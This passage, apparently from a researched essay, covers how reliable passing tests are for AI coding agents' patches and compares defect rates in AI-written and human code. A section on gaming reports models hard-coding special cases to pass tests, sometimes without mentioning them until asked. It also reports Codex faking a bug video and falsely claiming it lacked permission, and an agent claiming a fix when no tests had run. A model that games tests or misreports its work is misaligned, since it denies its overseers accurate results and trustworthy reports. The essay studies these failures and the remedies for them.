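The test correctly fails on the original code because no flush reaches the output at any step. With Qwen's patch, steps 1 and 3 each trigger a flush, but step 2, the only one the bug report was about, still doesn't. The test passes anyway because step 4 checks only whether a flush happened at some point.

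Gao fixed the test by clearing the mock's record after step 1 and checking it right after step 2. Qwen's patch then failed, while the official fix and the patches from the other model, Devstral, passed.

Many users would never notice the difference, because Qwen's version sends each piece of text as soon as the wrapper writes it. But if a program writes directly to the real output and then calls `flush()` on the wrapper, the text stays in the buffer. The patch also breaks output objects that can write but have no `flush` method. They worked before, but now every write to them through the wrapper ends in an error. The correct fix avoids this error by checking for the method first.

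The test is even weaker than the table suggests. When Gao deleted step 2, the correct fix still passed. Python probably flushes the wrapper when discarding it at the end of the test, and the mock records that flush too. So the official test can pass even if nobody calls the operation it is meant to check.

This is one bug and one patch from a small model, and Gao does not estimate how often such cases occur. Running more of a project's tests often helps. In two of Gao's other cases, a repair passed the tests the agent had to satisfy, but the project's wider tests exposed a new fault. Wider testing would not have helped here, since Qwen's patch also passed the additional official tests that Gao ran.

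In another case, Devstral's edit broke a function that the test runner needed in order to start. Neither of the requested sets of tests ran, but the agent still reported that it had fixed the bug. As in the PHP problem from 2015, the code being tested was also part of the system that tested it. A team can guard against this by treating "no result" as a failure.

### Working code with a security hole

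Tests also tend to cover what users should be able to do, while an attacker looks for something else. Suppose the shop has a function that counts the orders in a file by passing a command to the operating system's shell, and someone asks an agent to make it safe:

```python
import subprocess

def count_orders(filename):
    if len(filename) > 100:
        raise ValueError("filename too long")
    return subprocess.check_output("wc -l " + filename, shell=True)
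```

The agent has added the length check, and a test with `orders.csv` passes. But a semicolon separates commands in a shell, so a visitor who enters `orders.csv; rm orders.csv` gets the count and also deletes the file. At 25 characters, that entry is short enough to pass the length check.

In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) report a case much like this. An agent had to repair code that built a shell command from outside input. It limited the input's length and renamed some variables but kept the dangerous call, which it needed to remove. The patch still passed because the tests tried only harmless inputs.

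The researchers gave 150 security tasks to seven agent systems and got 1,030 usable results. Of these, 252 passed the functional checks but were flagged by a later security check, and manual review confirmed 170 as real weaknesses. In 48% of the confirmed cases, the agent had left out a necessary protection. In 21%, it had added one that an attacker could get around. In the remaining 31%, the repair had introduced a new weakness, such as a password written into the code. Some systems included an AI reviewer, which often approved the patch after checking only that it was complete.

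All seven systems ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model that is now very old, and Bai and colleagues picked tasks to collect many kinds of failure. Their 170 cases out of 1,030 therefore don't show how often today's agents leave such holes. But tests that use only harmless inputs can't distinguish a safe function from an unsafe one, no matter which model or person wrote it.

The study gives some support for using better checks instead of human readers. The later security check was automatic, combining Bandit, a free static analysis tool, with a score for risky patterns such as user input near a shell command. It caught all 170 known cases, but the researchers reviewed only the patches it had flagged, so nobody knows how many it missed. About a third of its alarms were false, and a person had to separate them from the real ones.

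### Why the same pass can deserve different amounts of trust

Gavran worried that tests might catch a smaller share of an agent's faults than of a programmer's. But two agents can deserve different amounts of trust even if the tests catch the same share of their faults, because one may write more faulty patches to begin with. Let *p* be the share of an agent's patches that are right before testing, *a* the share of right patches that pass, and *b* the share of wrong patches that pass. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a passing patch is right is

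$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{p\,a}{p\,a + (1-p)\,b}$$

Suppose two agents' patches go through the same tests, and every correct patch passes, as do 30% of incorrect ones. If the first agent gets 70 patches in 100 right, those 70 pass along with 9 of the 30 incorrect ones, so 70 / 79 = 89% of its passing patches are correct. If the second gets only 40 in 100 right, those 40 pass along with 18 of the 60 incorrect ones, so 40 / 58 = 69% of its passing patches are correct. A passing patch from the second agent is therefore nearly three times as likely to be wrong.

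Here are the results for several agents, with those tests and with stronger ones that let through only 5% of wrong patches:

| Right before testing | Right after a pass, weak tests (30%) | Right after a pass, strong tests (5%) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | 99% |
| 70% | 89% | 98% |
| 40% | 69% | 93% |
| 10% | 27% | 69% |

Passing code from an agent that is right 10% of the time and faces strong tests is exactly as likely to be correct as passing code from one that is right 40% of the time and faces weak tests. This also helps explain PraPR's 4%, because a program that tries huge numbers of small edits, nearly all of them wrong, needs extremely good tests before a pass is strong evidence that an edit is correct.

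How often code is correct before testing depends on both the task and the agent, so a difficult redesign that passes the tests deserves less trust than a routine change that passes them.

False rejections reduce the reliability of a failing result more than that of a passing one. If the tests also reject a fifth of correct patches, 86% of the first agent's passing patches are correct instead of 89%. But 40% of its failing patches are now correct, so a team that discards every failing patch will lose a lot of good work.

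The calculation treats each patch as a single attempt, but agents try again when a test fails. Suppose an agent solves 70% of tasks on the first attempt and can't solve the rest, and each wrong attempt has an independent 30% chance of passing. After up to ten attempts, $1 - 0.7^{10}$ = 97% of the unsolvable tasks will have produced a passing patch. Only 71% of the agent's passing patches are then right, compared with 70% if there were no tests. In practice an agent's attempts resemble each other, so the effect would be smaller, but Wu and colleagues give the same warning about systems that generate many candidates, since each candidate is another chance for a wrong patch to pass an incomplete test. A pass on the first attempt is better evidence than a pass on the tenth, but a team can only tell them apart if it records the number of attempts. If the agent also wrote the tests, the code and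 tests may share the same misunderstanding, which would let even more wrong patches through.

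## Can an agent's own tests be trusted as evidence?

An agent that writes both the code and the tests can make the same mistake in both. Suppose the shop's owner asks for a returns page and writes that customers may send an item back until 14 days after it arrives. The agent counts from the day of the order instead:

```python
from datetime import date, timedelta

def can_return(order, today):
    return today <= order["ordered"] + timedelta(days=14)

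order = {"ordered": date(2026, 3, 1), "arrived": date(2026, 3, 6)}

def test_last_day():
    assert can_return(order, date(2026, 3, 15))

def test_one_day_late():
    assert not can_return(order, date(2026, 3, 16))
```

Both tests pass, but the function is wrong because this customer has until 20 March. The agent misread the request, then used the same misreading to write the function and to work out the tests' expected results. The tests would still do well in mutation testing. They check the last day the function allows and the day after, so they would fail if `<=` were changed to `<`, or 14 to 13 or 15.

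If a programmer later corrects the function to count from the arrival date, the second test will fail, and an agent told to keep all tests passing may put the mistake back.

More tests of this kind can catch more of the agent's slips, but not its misreadings of the request. Suppose that out of 100 changes, an agent gets 85 right, makes a slip in 10 and misreads the request in 5. If its tests catch 8 of the slips and none of the misreadings, 92 changes pass and 7 of those (7.6%) are wrong. If the tests caught all 10 slips, 90 changes would pass and 5 of those (5.6%) would still be wrong.

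### How well agents turn a specification into tests

Even when agents understand a request, their tests leave large gaps. Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *TestSuiteBench*, gave agents detailed specifications of 165 command-line programs, without the code, and had them write a full set of tests for each. The researchers ran those tests on the correct program and on faulty copies, about 74 per program, each of which broke one requirement. Separately, they had the same agents write the programs from the same specifications. These are the results for the four strongest agents:

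| Model | Faulty copies caught | Tests that accept the correct program | Reference tests that the agent's own program passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 96.1% | 91.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 94.3% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9% | 88.2% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 94.4% | 86.9% |

The agents could build most of what the specifications described, but their tests would have missed about half or more of the planted faults. Many tests tried a feature once and left out combinations. For example, one program had to search several files, and a faulty copy ignored the second file. GPT-5.6 Sol tested with a single file and missed the fault, while Claude Opus 5 tested with two and found it.

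The faults were hard to find by design. Nearly three quarters of them made only one test fail in a reference set that typically had several hundred, so agents may well catch a larger share of everyday bugs. But few real projects have such good specifications. When Egashira and colleagues replaced the specifications with the developers' documentation for 30 of the programs, GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 25.5% to 4.0%.

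An agent usually has existing code to look at when it writes tests, and that code may be wrong. *SpecGuardBench* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters. In each of 291 tasks, an agent received one requirement, the codebase and an implementation, and wrote checks for the requirement. The checks counted as faithful if they rejected a faulty version that passed the existing tests and accepted all the correct versions, including ones that differed in ways the requirement left open. When given a correct implementation, the best of four agents wrote faithful checks for 62.9% of the tasks.

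The researchers then repeated 100 of the tasks with the faulty version as the example. The agents had instructions to follow the requirement rather than the code, but their scores dropped by 19 to 31 points. Claude Opus 5 fell from 52% to 21%. When its checks rejected the faulty code, it nearly always concluded that the checks were wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol nearly always concluded, correctly, that the code was wrong, but it also checked for details that the requirement didn't mention, and its checks rejected the correct version in 29% of the tasks.

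An agent can try out its checks before relying on them, but that trial may contain the same mistake. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to write programs that decide whether a task has been completed correctly, using 222 tasks. They scored the programs on 4,993 hidden examples of right and wrong solutions. Only 47 of the tasks involved changing code. The others included banking requests and calls to software tools.

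The checking programs rejected 79% to 96% of the wrong solutions, depending on the model, but accepted only 21% to 70% of the correct ones. GPT-6 Astra did best overall, rejecting 95% of the wrong solutions and accepting 67% of the correct ones. A high rejection rate alone doesn't show that a program can recognize wrong solutions, because a program that rejects everything will also reject every wrong one. In the records that Yin and colleagues analyzed, such programs caused about nine in ten of the rejections of correct solutions.

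The researchers also read 16 faulty checking programs, chosen to explain failures rather than to show how common each kind was. In eight cases, the agent had tested its program only on solutions that its own mistaken rule allowed. One program, meant to judge fixes for a Django bug, rejected any fix that edited certain files, although the task permitted such edits. The agent tested it with a fix to a different file, which passed, but testing more fixes to that file would not have exposed the mistake. In the other eight cases, the agent submitted its program without ever having seen it accept a complete correct solution.

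### Tests in merged pull requests

Agents' tests in real projects may also rely too heavily on mocks, which are stand-ins for other code. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) finds that coding agents are more likely than other contributors to change tests and to add mocks. Mocks make tests fast and repeatable, and they let developers test payments without charging a real card. But if an online shop's tests use a mock payment service that always answers "paid", they will pass even if the shop sends amounts in euros and the real service expects cents. According to the study, tests with mocks are easy to generate but may be worse at checking how parts of a program work together.

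The best evidence on what agents' tests add to merged code concerns attempts to make software faster. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 1,262 such attempts by six agents and reran 30 that maintainers had merged. They could run the accompanying tests on the old, slow code in 28 cases. The tests passed in 17 of them, so passing did not show that the new code was faster. One test allowed 100 milliseconds for a calculation that took the old code about 41 microseconds, so it would have failed only if the calculation had become more than 2,000 times slower. Nine of the 30 changes produced no significant speedup or made the program slower.

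The 17 out of 28 would look much worse if these changes were bug fixes. Making a program faster shouldn't change its results, so an ordinary test of those results should pass before and after. But the tests didn't reliably catch changes in the results. Qi and colleagues generated additional tests and found that 14 of the 30 changes had altered the program's behavior in ways the changes' descriptions didn't mention. In one project, a limiter that blocks clients for sending too many requests could, after the change, let a blocked client back in once more than 1,024 clients were active. In another, a faster search failed to find items added in descending order.

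The sample was small, and the researchers chose changes that included tests and that they could run, so the proportions may not hold for agents' work in general. The results still show that maintainers sometimes merge tests that would have passed without the change.

### When agents game the tests

All of these failures can come from an honest attempt, unlike gaming, which means making a test pass without doing what the request asked. If someone gave the agent a failing test for a return on 20 March, it could add a line to `can_return` that returns `True` on that date and leave the rule unchanged.

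Training can encourage such shortcuts. A developer gives a model a codebase and a task, and lets it make many attempts. A program runs hidden tests on each attempt and rewards those that pass, which makes the model more likely to work the same way again. A shortcut that passes earns the same reward as an honest solution. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) reports that leading coding models trained and scored this way tend to obtain the answers to hard tasks instead of working them out.

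Researchers define gaming slightly differently. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) lets agents read the test files but counts copying the expected answers into their code as gaming. It also counts some edits to the tests as gaming, even when the final code is correct. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) separates code that works only on the visible tests from changes to the tests themselves or to the software that runs them.

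When an agent's code passes its tests, it is often hard to tell whether the agent solved the task or gamed the tests. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) changes the tests so that they contradict the specification. No solution that follows the specification can pass, so every pass counts as gaming. On its tasks that pair real codebases with conflicting tests, GPT-5 passed 54% of the time.

Two studies from autumn 2026 apply the method to newer models. For *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) wrote 20 small Python tasks, each with four correct tests and one wrong one. In one task, the function had to ignore punctuation when checking for palindromes, but a test expected it to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) uses harder programming problems from *ImpossibleBench*.

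| Study | Model | Rate of gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Ozer and Nti | GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% |
| | Qwen3.7-Plus | 69% |
| | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65% |
| | Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% |
| Ghosh | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 21.7% |
| | Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.8% |
| | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7% |

These rates depend heavily on the task and the instructions, as the two results for Claude Sonnet 5.5 show. Half of its tasks in Ghosh's study had tests that contradicted each other, and it passed none of those tasks. In the other half, where one expected answer was wrong, it passed 43%. The rates are also weak evidence of how often agents game tests that they could pass honestly. Neither study includes a GPT-6 model.

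Some of this gaming may come from conflicting instructions. Ozer and Nti told the agents to follow the specification, but also told them that the task was accepted when all the tests passed. When they added a sentence saying that the specification takes priority, the agents did not game the tests in any of 280 further runs across seven models. Ghosh got a similar result by telling Claude Sonnet 5.5 not to write special cases for tests. The number of tasks it gamed fell from 22 of 60 to one, and it still solved the ordinary tasks as often. Teams should add such a sentence to their instructions, since doing so takes only a minute.

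It should also ask the agent for a report. In all 52 cases in Ghosh's main study, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 never mentioned their special cases while they worked. When he asked for a final report on what they had changed and why, they admitted every one.

An agent's account of its own testing isn't always reliable. In mid-2025, OpenAI's Codex faked a video of a bug for Luu. It had first named two or three changes that couldn't have caused the bug, then settled on a plausible one and said it had confirmed this with a test. When Luu asked for a video of the bug in the full product, Codex falsely claimed that it didn't have permission to make one and offered a video from a test browser instead. It had built an artificial page in that browser to make the bug appear.

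By then Luu had an explanation, a test result and a video that all agreed, but they had all come from the same agent.

### Which remedies work

The easiest remedy is Willison's rule that a new test should fail without the change. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured the rule's effect on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, using a small open model, Qwen3-Coder-30B. The agent wrote a short program to reproduce each bug, and the system ran that program with and without the patch. If the program passed both times, the patch got no credit and the agent looked for the bug elsewhere.

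The full method solved 52.8% of the problems, compared with 46.8% for a method that made eight attempts at each problem and took about twice as many steps. Without the run on the old code, the full method solved 47.4%, so that check accounts for most of the gain. The effect may be smaller for stronger models, which make fewer of these mistakes.

Requiring a test to fail on the old code can't catch a misreading shared by the new code and its tests. Both tests for the returns page fail on the old code because `can_return` didn't exist, as would almost any test for a new feature. The Django test in Gao's example also failed on the old code, then passed with a patch that left the requested operation broken.

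Telling an agent to attack its own patch didn't help when Mohsin and colleagues tested it. The agent had to assume that its fix was wrong, work out the correct behavior again from the bug report and try to break the patch, up to three times. It solved 36.8% of the problems, while an agent that made a single attempt solved 37.8% with less than a quarter of the steps. Between 78% and 85% of the reviews led to no change in the code. A stronger model might do better, but a team shouldn't count a clean self-review as much extra evidence without measuring whether it helps.

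Giving the testing to a separate agent has better support, although the results depend on what the tester has to find. Ghosh had Claude Sonnet 5.5 review the work of the three Claude models. It caught all 55 cases of gaming and wrongly flagged five of 202 honest solutions. Most of the gaming cases were Sonnet's own, so the same model could catch them once it was given the role of reviewer. The cases were also plain special cases, left undisguised in the code. Luu finds that independent agents, particularly ones he tells to be contrarian, greatly reduce false bug reports, but he gives no figures.

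Adding tests from other models helps less with ordinary gaps in tests. Claude Opus 5's tests caught 54% of all the planted faults in *TestSuiteBench*, and adding the tests from GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash raised this to 59%.

Training the model that writes the tests looks more promising. Mohsin and colleagues rewarded their model for writing tests that rejected wrong patches, then ran its tests on a fixed set of right and wrong patches from several sources. Before training, its tests accepted 68% of the right patches and 30% of the wrong ones. After training, they accepted 80% of the right patches and 12.6% of the wrong ones. If half of an agent's patches are right, a patch that passes the tests has a 69% chance of being right before training and an 86% chance after it.

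The tester trained on deliberately broken code. It rejected 91% of faults like those in its training, but only 74% of the wrong repairs that other AI systems had produced in normal work.

Teams can also hide the tests from the agent. Stopping it from editing them isn't enough. In all 55 of Ghosh's cases, the agent left the tests unchanged and wrote a special case into its own code, which it could do because it had read the expected answer. Hidden tests, such as StrongDM's scenarios, prevent this. They are less useful if the agent sees the results and keeps trying, because it can learn from its failures what they check.

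Hidden tests still need a source for their right answers. Writing tests from the specification before the code exists at least stops the tester from copying mistakes out of the code, which was the problem in *SpecGuardBench*. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) gives the example of a rule that a shop must pay a refund exactly once, however often the request arrives. A tester can send the request twice and check that the shop pays only once. The paper describes the practice but doesn't measure whether it reduces faults.

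*SpecGuard* (2026) uses the same separation to find bad tests before a coding agent starts work. One agent writes a formal specification from the request and the codebase without seeing the tests. Another part of the system states what the tests require, and the proof checker Lean confirms any contradiction between the two. This method could have caught the faulty palindrome test. But if the agent that writes the specification misreads the request, the system may flag a good test as faulty.

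Writing the tests first doesn't prevent a misreading either, if the same agent writes the tests and the code. It would have counted the 14 days from the order date whichever it wrote first. The owner could have prevented this by including one example in the request, such as that a customer can return an item on 20 March if it arrived on 6 March. A test based on that example would fail on the agent's code.

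## Does AI-written code fail more often than human code?

When an agent misreads a task but its code passes the tests, people often discover the mistake only after the merge, when a customer complains and somebody has to fix the code. Researchers can therefore compare agents with programmers by counting how many fixes their merged changes later need.

In open-source projects from 2025 and early 2026, agents' code needed bug fixes about one and a half times as often as human code. AI compares better on reverts, which undo an earlier change, and Google's programmers reverted AI code slightly less often than human code. The average-performance argument holds only if AI does less harm than people. By spring 2026 agents hadn't clearly met that condition, but they were close enough that the answer depends on what a study counts.

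### Fixes within a month of the merge

In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) made the most direct comparison. They took merged pull requests from five agents and from people working on the same projects, each of which had at least 500 stars (bookmarks from GitHub users). For each pull request, they checked whether a bug fix that edited at least one of the same files reached the project within the next 30 days.

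Two changes can touch the same file for unrelated reasons, so Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether the second change in each pair fixed the first. In a spot check, a human agreed with the model on 54 of the 60 pairs it had labeled as fixes.

Over the same period, 74 of 2,012 agent changes (3.68%) needed a verified fix, compared with 95 of 4,063 human changes (2.34%). The odds of a fix are the number of changes that needed one divided by the number that didn't. An odds ratio divides the agents' odds by the human odds:

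$$\frac{74 / 1938}{95 / 3968} \approx 1.59$$

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues report an odds ratio of 1.62, because they compare agents with people within each project and then combine the results from 218 projects. This stops a project with unusually buggy code from distorting the comparison. For events this rare, an odds ratio is close to the ratio of the two probabilities, so an agent's change was about 60% more likely to need a fix than a person's. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.10 to 2.39, so the true increase could be as small as 10% or well over 100%.

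The gap is about 1.3 extra fixes per 100 changes. Both rates are probably too low, since the search misses fixes that came after 30 days, touched only other files or were part of a larger change.

Some of the gap may come from how people work with agents. The agent that wrote the code also made 69.6% of the fixes to it, and half of all fixes arrived within a week. A programmer who notices a slip may correct it before merging, while someone using an agent may merge first and ask for a second pull request. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) examined 20 cases where the agent Devin edited its own merged code and found that 14 continued the original task. A verified fix still means that the first version was wrong, but a fault that the agent repairs the next day usually does little harm.

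The number of commits in an agent's change, visible before the merge, helped predict whether the change would need a fix. Within a project, an agent's change with ten times as many commits as another had 6.1 times the odds of needing one. The extra commits may reflect repeated failed attempts or a harder task.

### Following every line of code

Xia and Miller tracked lines of code instead of pull requests. They recorded the lines merged into 182 open-source projects between May 2025 and May 2026, and noted when a later commit changed or deleted each one. A changed line hasn't necessarily failed, because the shop might have raised its free-shipping limit from 50 to 60 euros. So Xia and Miller also sorted the later commits by purpose to separate out corrective maintenance, the edits that fix faults.

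Agents wrote much of their code late in that period, so it had less time to need changing. A simple count would make it look better than it was. A hazard ratio avoids this by comparing lines of the same age that nobody has changed yet. If bug fixes change 2 of every 1,000 such human lines in a given week and 3 of every 1,000 agent lines, the hazard ratio for that week is 1.5. Here are the averages over the whole period, comparing lines only within the same project:

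| What happened to the line | Hazard ratio, agent to human | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any change | 1.11 | 0.85 to 1.45 |
| Any corrective change | 1.49 | 1.05 to 2.12 |
| Bug fix | 1.51 | 1.06 to 2.16 |
| Security fix | 1.20 | 0.82 to 1.75 |
| Revert | 1.42 | 0.57 to 3.54 |

The 11% excess in overall changes to agent-written lines, compared with human-written ones, could easily be chance, but the 49% excess in corrective changes probably isn't. In a second model, which allows for lines that disappear for other reasons before anyone can fix them, the excess in corrective changes is 46%. Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agent lines and 2.7% of human lines.

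Automatic scanners also raised 14% more security warnings per line for agents' source code than for human code, and serious warnings were 51% more frequent. But *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) used a simpler search for risky patterns, such as passwords written into the code, and found them in 2.9% of agents' pull requests and 4.6% of human ones. Neither method confirms that an attacker could exploit what it finds.

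In some projects, agent lines changed much sooner than human lines, and in others much later. The ratio tended to be about 6% higher for every extra 10 percentage points of changes merged without review. This is only weak support for keeping human review, because the analysis counted every change to a line, including harmless ones, and the six project characteristics that Xia and Miller considered explained only 6% of the variation between projects. Teams that skip review may also be less careful in other ways.

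### Results that change with the method

Rahman and colleagues tested how far such findings depend on the researcher's choices. They ran 88 different analyses of how long 854,139 lines from 2,802 merged pull requests lasted. For instance, they varied whether each line or each pull request counted equally, and whether to include third-party code copied into a project.

Code from agents that work under a developer's supervision, mostly GitHub Copilot, lasted longer than human code in 24 of 44 analyses, showed no clear difference in 19, and didn't last as long in one. Code from Devin, which works more independently, showed no clear difference in 40 of 44.

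The result for Devin could depend on whether the analysis accounts for the fact that lines in the same project often change together. A thousand such lines carry much less information than a thousand unrelated ones. Devin's code looked shorter-lived than human code in 15 of the 22 comparisons across projects when Rahman and colleagues ignored this, but in only three when they accounted for it. A single pull request also contained 41.7% of all Devin's lines, so an analysis that counts every line equally largely measures what happened to that pull request.

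They also reran Xia and Miller's analysis of corrective maintenance on their own data. Agents' code needed less correction than human code when keyword rules sorted the commits (a hazard ratio of 0.68), and more when language models sorted them (1.37). Both results could be due to chance.

Keyword rules can misclassify style changes as bug fixes, as they did with a commit that only restyled some code but had the message "fix: update PHP SDK code style to fix failing workflow". On 618 commits labelled by hand, the language models matched the human labels about as well as two people matched each other, and the keyword rules did much worse. After adjusting for the models' errors, Rahman and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of the later edits fixed a defect, whether an agent or a person had written the code.

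Xia and Miller also start with keyword rules and use a language model only for unclear cases. The resulting labels closely matched one author's own labels on a sample of 100 commits, but the 49% excess is still less certain than its confidence interval suggests. It does agree with the result from Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, who used a model to check each suspected fix.

### How often teams undo AI changes

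Programmers usually revert a change because it broke something. Kraishan followed 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days, and *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* counts reverted commits:

| Source | Agent | Agent changes reverted | Human changes reverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kraishan | Codex | 6.1% | 11.5% |
| | Claude Code | 10.5% | 11.5% |
| | Cursor | 11.4% | 11.5% |
| | GitHub Copilot | 12.5% | 11.5% |
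| | Devin | 14.5% | 11.5% |
| *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* | Claude Code | 1.1% | 1.6% |
| | Aider | 0.17% | 0.90% |
| | OpenHands | 1.38% | 1.03% |

In Kraishan's data, only Codex and Devin differ from people by more than chance would explain. At least 8,000 of Codex's 17,756 changes came from projects that supplied no human changes for comparison. Those projects may revert fewer changes, which could help explain Codex's impressive result.

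Kraishan's rates also look too high. He searched commit messages for reverts that touched the file each pull request had changed most, so some may have undone someone else's work on that file.

*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* also tries to trace bugs to their source. When a person fixed a bug, the previous change to that file came from Claude Code only a third as often as its share of commits would predict. But the method counts only fixes by people, so if agents usually repair their own code, as Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found, it misses most fixes to that code.

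The previous change to a file may not have caused the bug. *Rethinking SZZ Search Strategies* (2026) points out that the faulty code can be outside the lines a programmer edits to fix it. In that study, Claude Code searched project histories for the commits that had introduced known bugs. It scored 0.771, higher than ten established methods, on a scale where 1 would mean finding every such commit and flagging no others.

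### Google's data

A company can avoid most of the guesswork about authorship by recording who wrote each piece of code as it is written. Tran, Lewis and colleagues (2026) did this at Google in *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production*. They followed 3.52 million changes from April 2025 to April 2026, while AI's share of new code in the main programming languages rose from 29% to 69%. Their detailed comparison covers C++ and groups code from agents with suggestions that programmers accepted while typing.

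Programmers reverted AI changes about 0.9 times as often as human ones. But AI changes failed to build about 1.3 times as often and had about 1.3 times as many findings from sanitizers, tools that catch faults such as memory errors while a program runs. Reviewers also raised 1.92 times as many objections to AI changes that the author had to resolve before merging. Size may partly explain these higher rates, since the median AI change had 89 lines and the median human change had 33. The size difference also makes the lower revert rate more impressive.

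Tran and colleagues conclude that Google's automatic checks and reviewers caught most of the serious faults in time. So the result supports letting AI write code at a company with strong checks, but it can't show what would happen if the company merged the same code without anyone reading it.

Over the year, the use of computing power also grew about 5% more for functions written mostly by AI than for those written mostly by humans, and memory use grew about 8% more. Reverts don't measure these differences.

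### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a business software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work.

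The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load about doubled. The company relied increasingly on AI reviewers:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An AI review | 19% | 84% |

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, and reverts made up a slightly smaller share of all pull requests than before. They also found no sign that developers opened extra bug fixes in the two weeks after merging AI-written changes, though they couldn't check whether a fix touched the same files.

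This is encouraging for people who want less human review, because almost a third of changes ended up with none. But He and colleagues had no data on incidents or customer-reported bugs. They also estimate that AI use raised bug-fix pull requests per developer 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. They couldn't tell whether developers were using the extra capacity to clear old bugs or were repairing new ones.

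The company also gave its engineers unlimited AI tools and had many new codebases, where AI raised output most. A company with older software and tighter budgets may get different results.

### Figures from companies that sell tools

CodeRabbit announced in December 2025 that AI code produces about 1.7 times as many "issues" as human code. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) lists the announcement as a source, next to an article that calls the issues "bugs" in its title. An issue in a code review can be much less serious than a bug, so the figure doesn't measure how often code fails after release.

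According to *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), Faros AI reported in 2025 that teams with high AI use merged 98% more pull requests and had 9% more bugs. If both figures describe the same teams, bugs per pull request fell by about 45%. In the Faros figures that Osmani cites, however, incidents per pull request more than tripled. Bugs and incidents aren't the same, and neither set of figures separates the effect of AI from other changes at those companies.

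### Agents and people do different work

Agents and people don't get the same tasks. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* reports that new features made up 43.0% of agents' pull requests and 29.4% of human ones in AIDev, the dataset that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues used. They adjusted their comparison for the project but not for the kind of task, and new features probably need more fixes than documentation or small tidy-ups.

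This difference could account for much of the gap but probably not all of it. Even if only new features ever needed fixing, and agents built them exactly as well as people, the agents' fix rate would be 43.0 / 29.4 = 1.46 times the human rate. The measured ratio was about 1.6. The calculation is rough, because agents may also get harder or easier features than people do.

The kind of work researchers see also depends on whether they look at pull requests or direct commits. New features made up 45% of Devin's pull requests but only 21% of the commits it made directly, where bug fixes were more common. Researchers who study pull requests may therefore judge the same agent on different work than those who study commits.

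### People filter and repair code before the merge

Every comparison of merged code leaves out the changes that people rejected. Projects merged 76.8% of agents' pull requests and 82.8% of human ones, according to *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026). Maintainers in METR's study would have rejected about half of the patches they reviewed, all of which had already passed the tests. The agent code in comparisons of merged code was therefore selected more strictly than the human code.

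Some AI-written code is partly human work. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 364 merged agent pull requests and found that people had given the agent feedback or added their own commits in 56 (15.4%). All but two of those 56 came from Copilot or Devin.

Reviewers also treat agents' pull requests differently from human ones. In projects with both kinds, a person took part in 42% of the reviews of agents' work and 47% of the reviews of human work, based on figures in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026). About a quarter of the human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent.

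Human programmers also make mistakes that they correct before anybody sees them. *Between the Commits* (2026) used session transcripts to count such mistakes by Claude in an entirely AI-written codebase. In about 105 rounds of writing code, Claude found and corrected four faults in the program and eight in its tests before committing. The paper's author knows of no comparable figure for people, because bug trackers and project histories record only what happens after a commit.

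### Nobody knows exactly who wrote what

Agents often leave no reliable signature. Searching for Claude Code's own account finds only 28,154 of the 850,157 commits that *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* attributes to it by combining methods. Codex opened 814,522 pull requests in AIDev, but the same paper found only 843 of its commits. Xia and Miller accept that some of their "human" code was probably written with AI help.

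Mislabelling tends to make a real difference look smaller. Suppose agents' changes need fixes 4% of the time and human changes 2%, but a quarter of the changes labelled human were made by agents. The measured human rate is then 0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 4% = 2.5%, and the ratio of the agent rate to the human rate drops from 2 to 1.6.

Mislabeling human-written code as AI-written has a similar effect. In an earlier study, Rahman and colleagues checked 325 merged pull requests labeled as agents' work in AIDev. They judged that people had written the substantive changes in 6.2% of them and had shared the work with agents in another 21.8%.

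### The evidence is behind the agents

The studies by Takerngsaksiri, Kraishan and Rahman all use AIDev data that ends in mid-2025, so they aren't three independent tests, whether they agree or disagree. Google's data and He's end in April 2026, and Xia and Miller's in May. All the evidence predates the models that led FrontierCode 2.0 in October.

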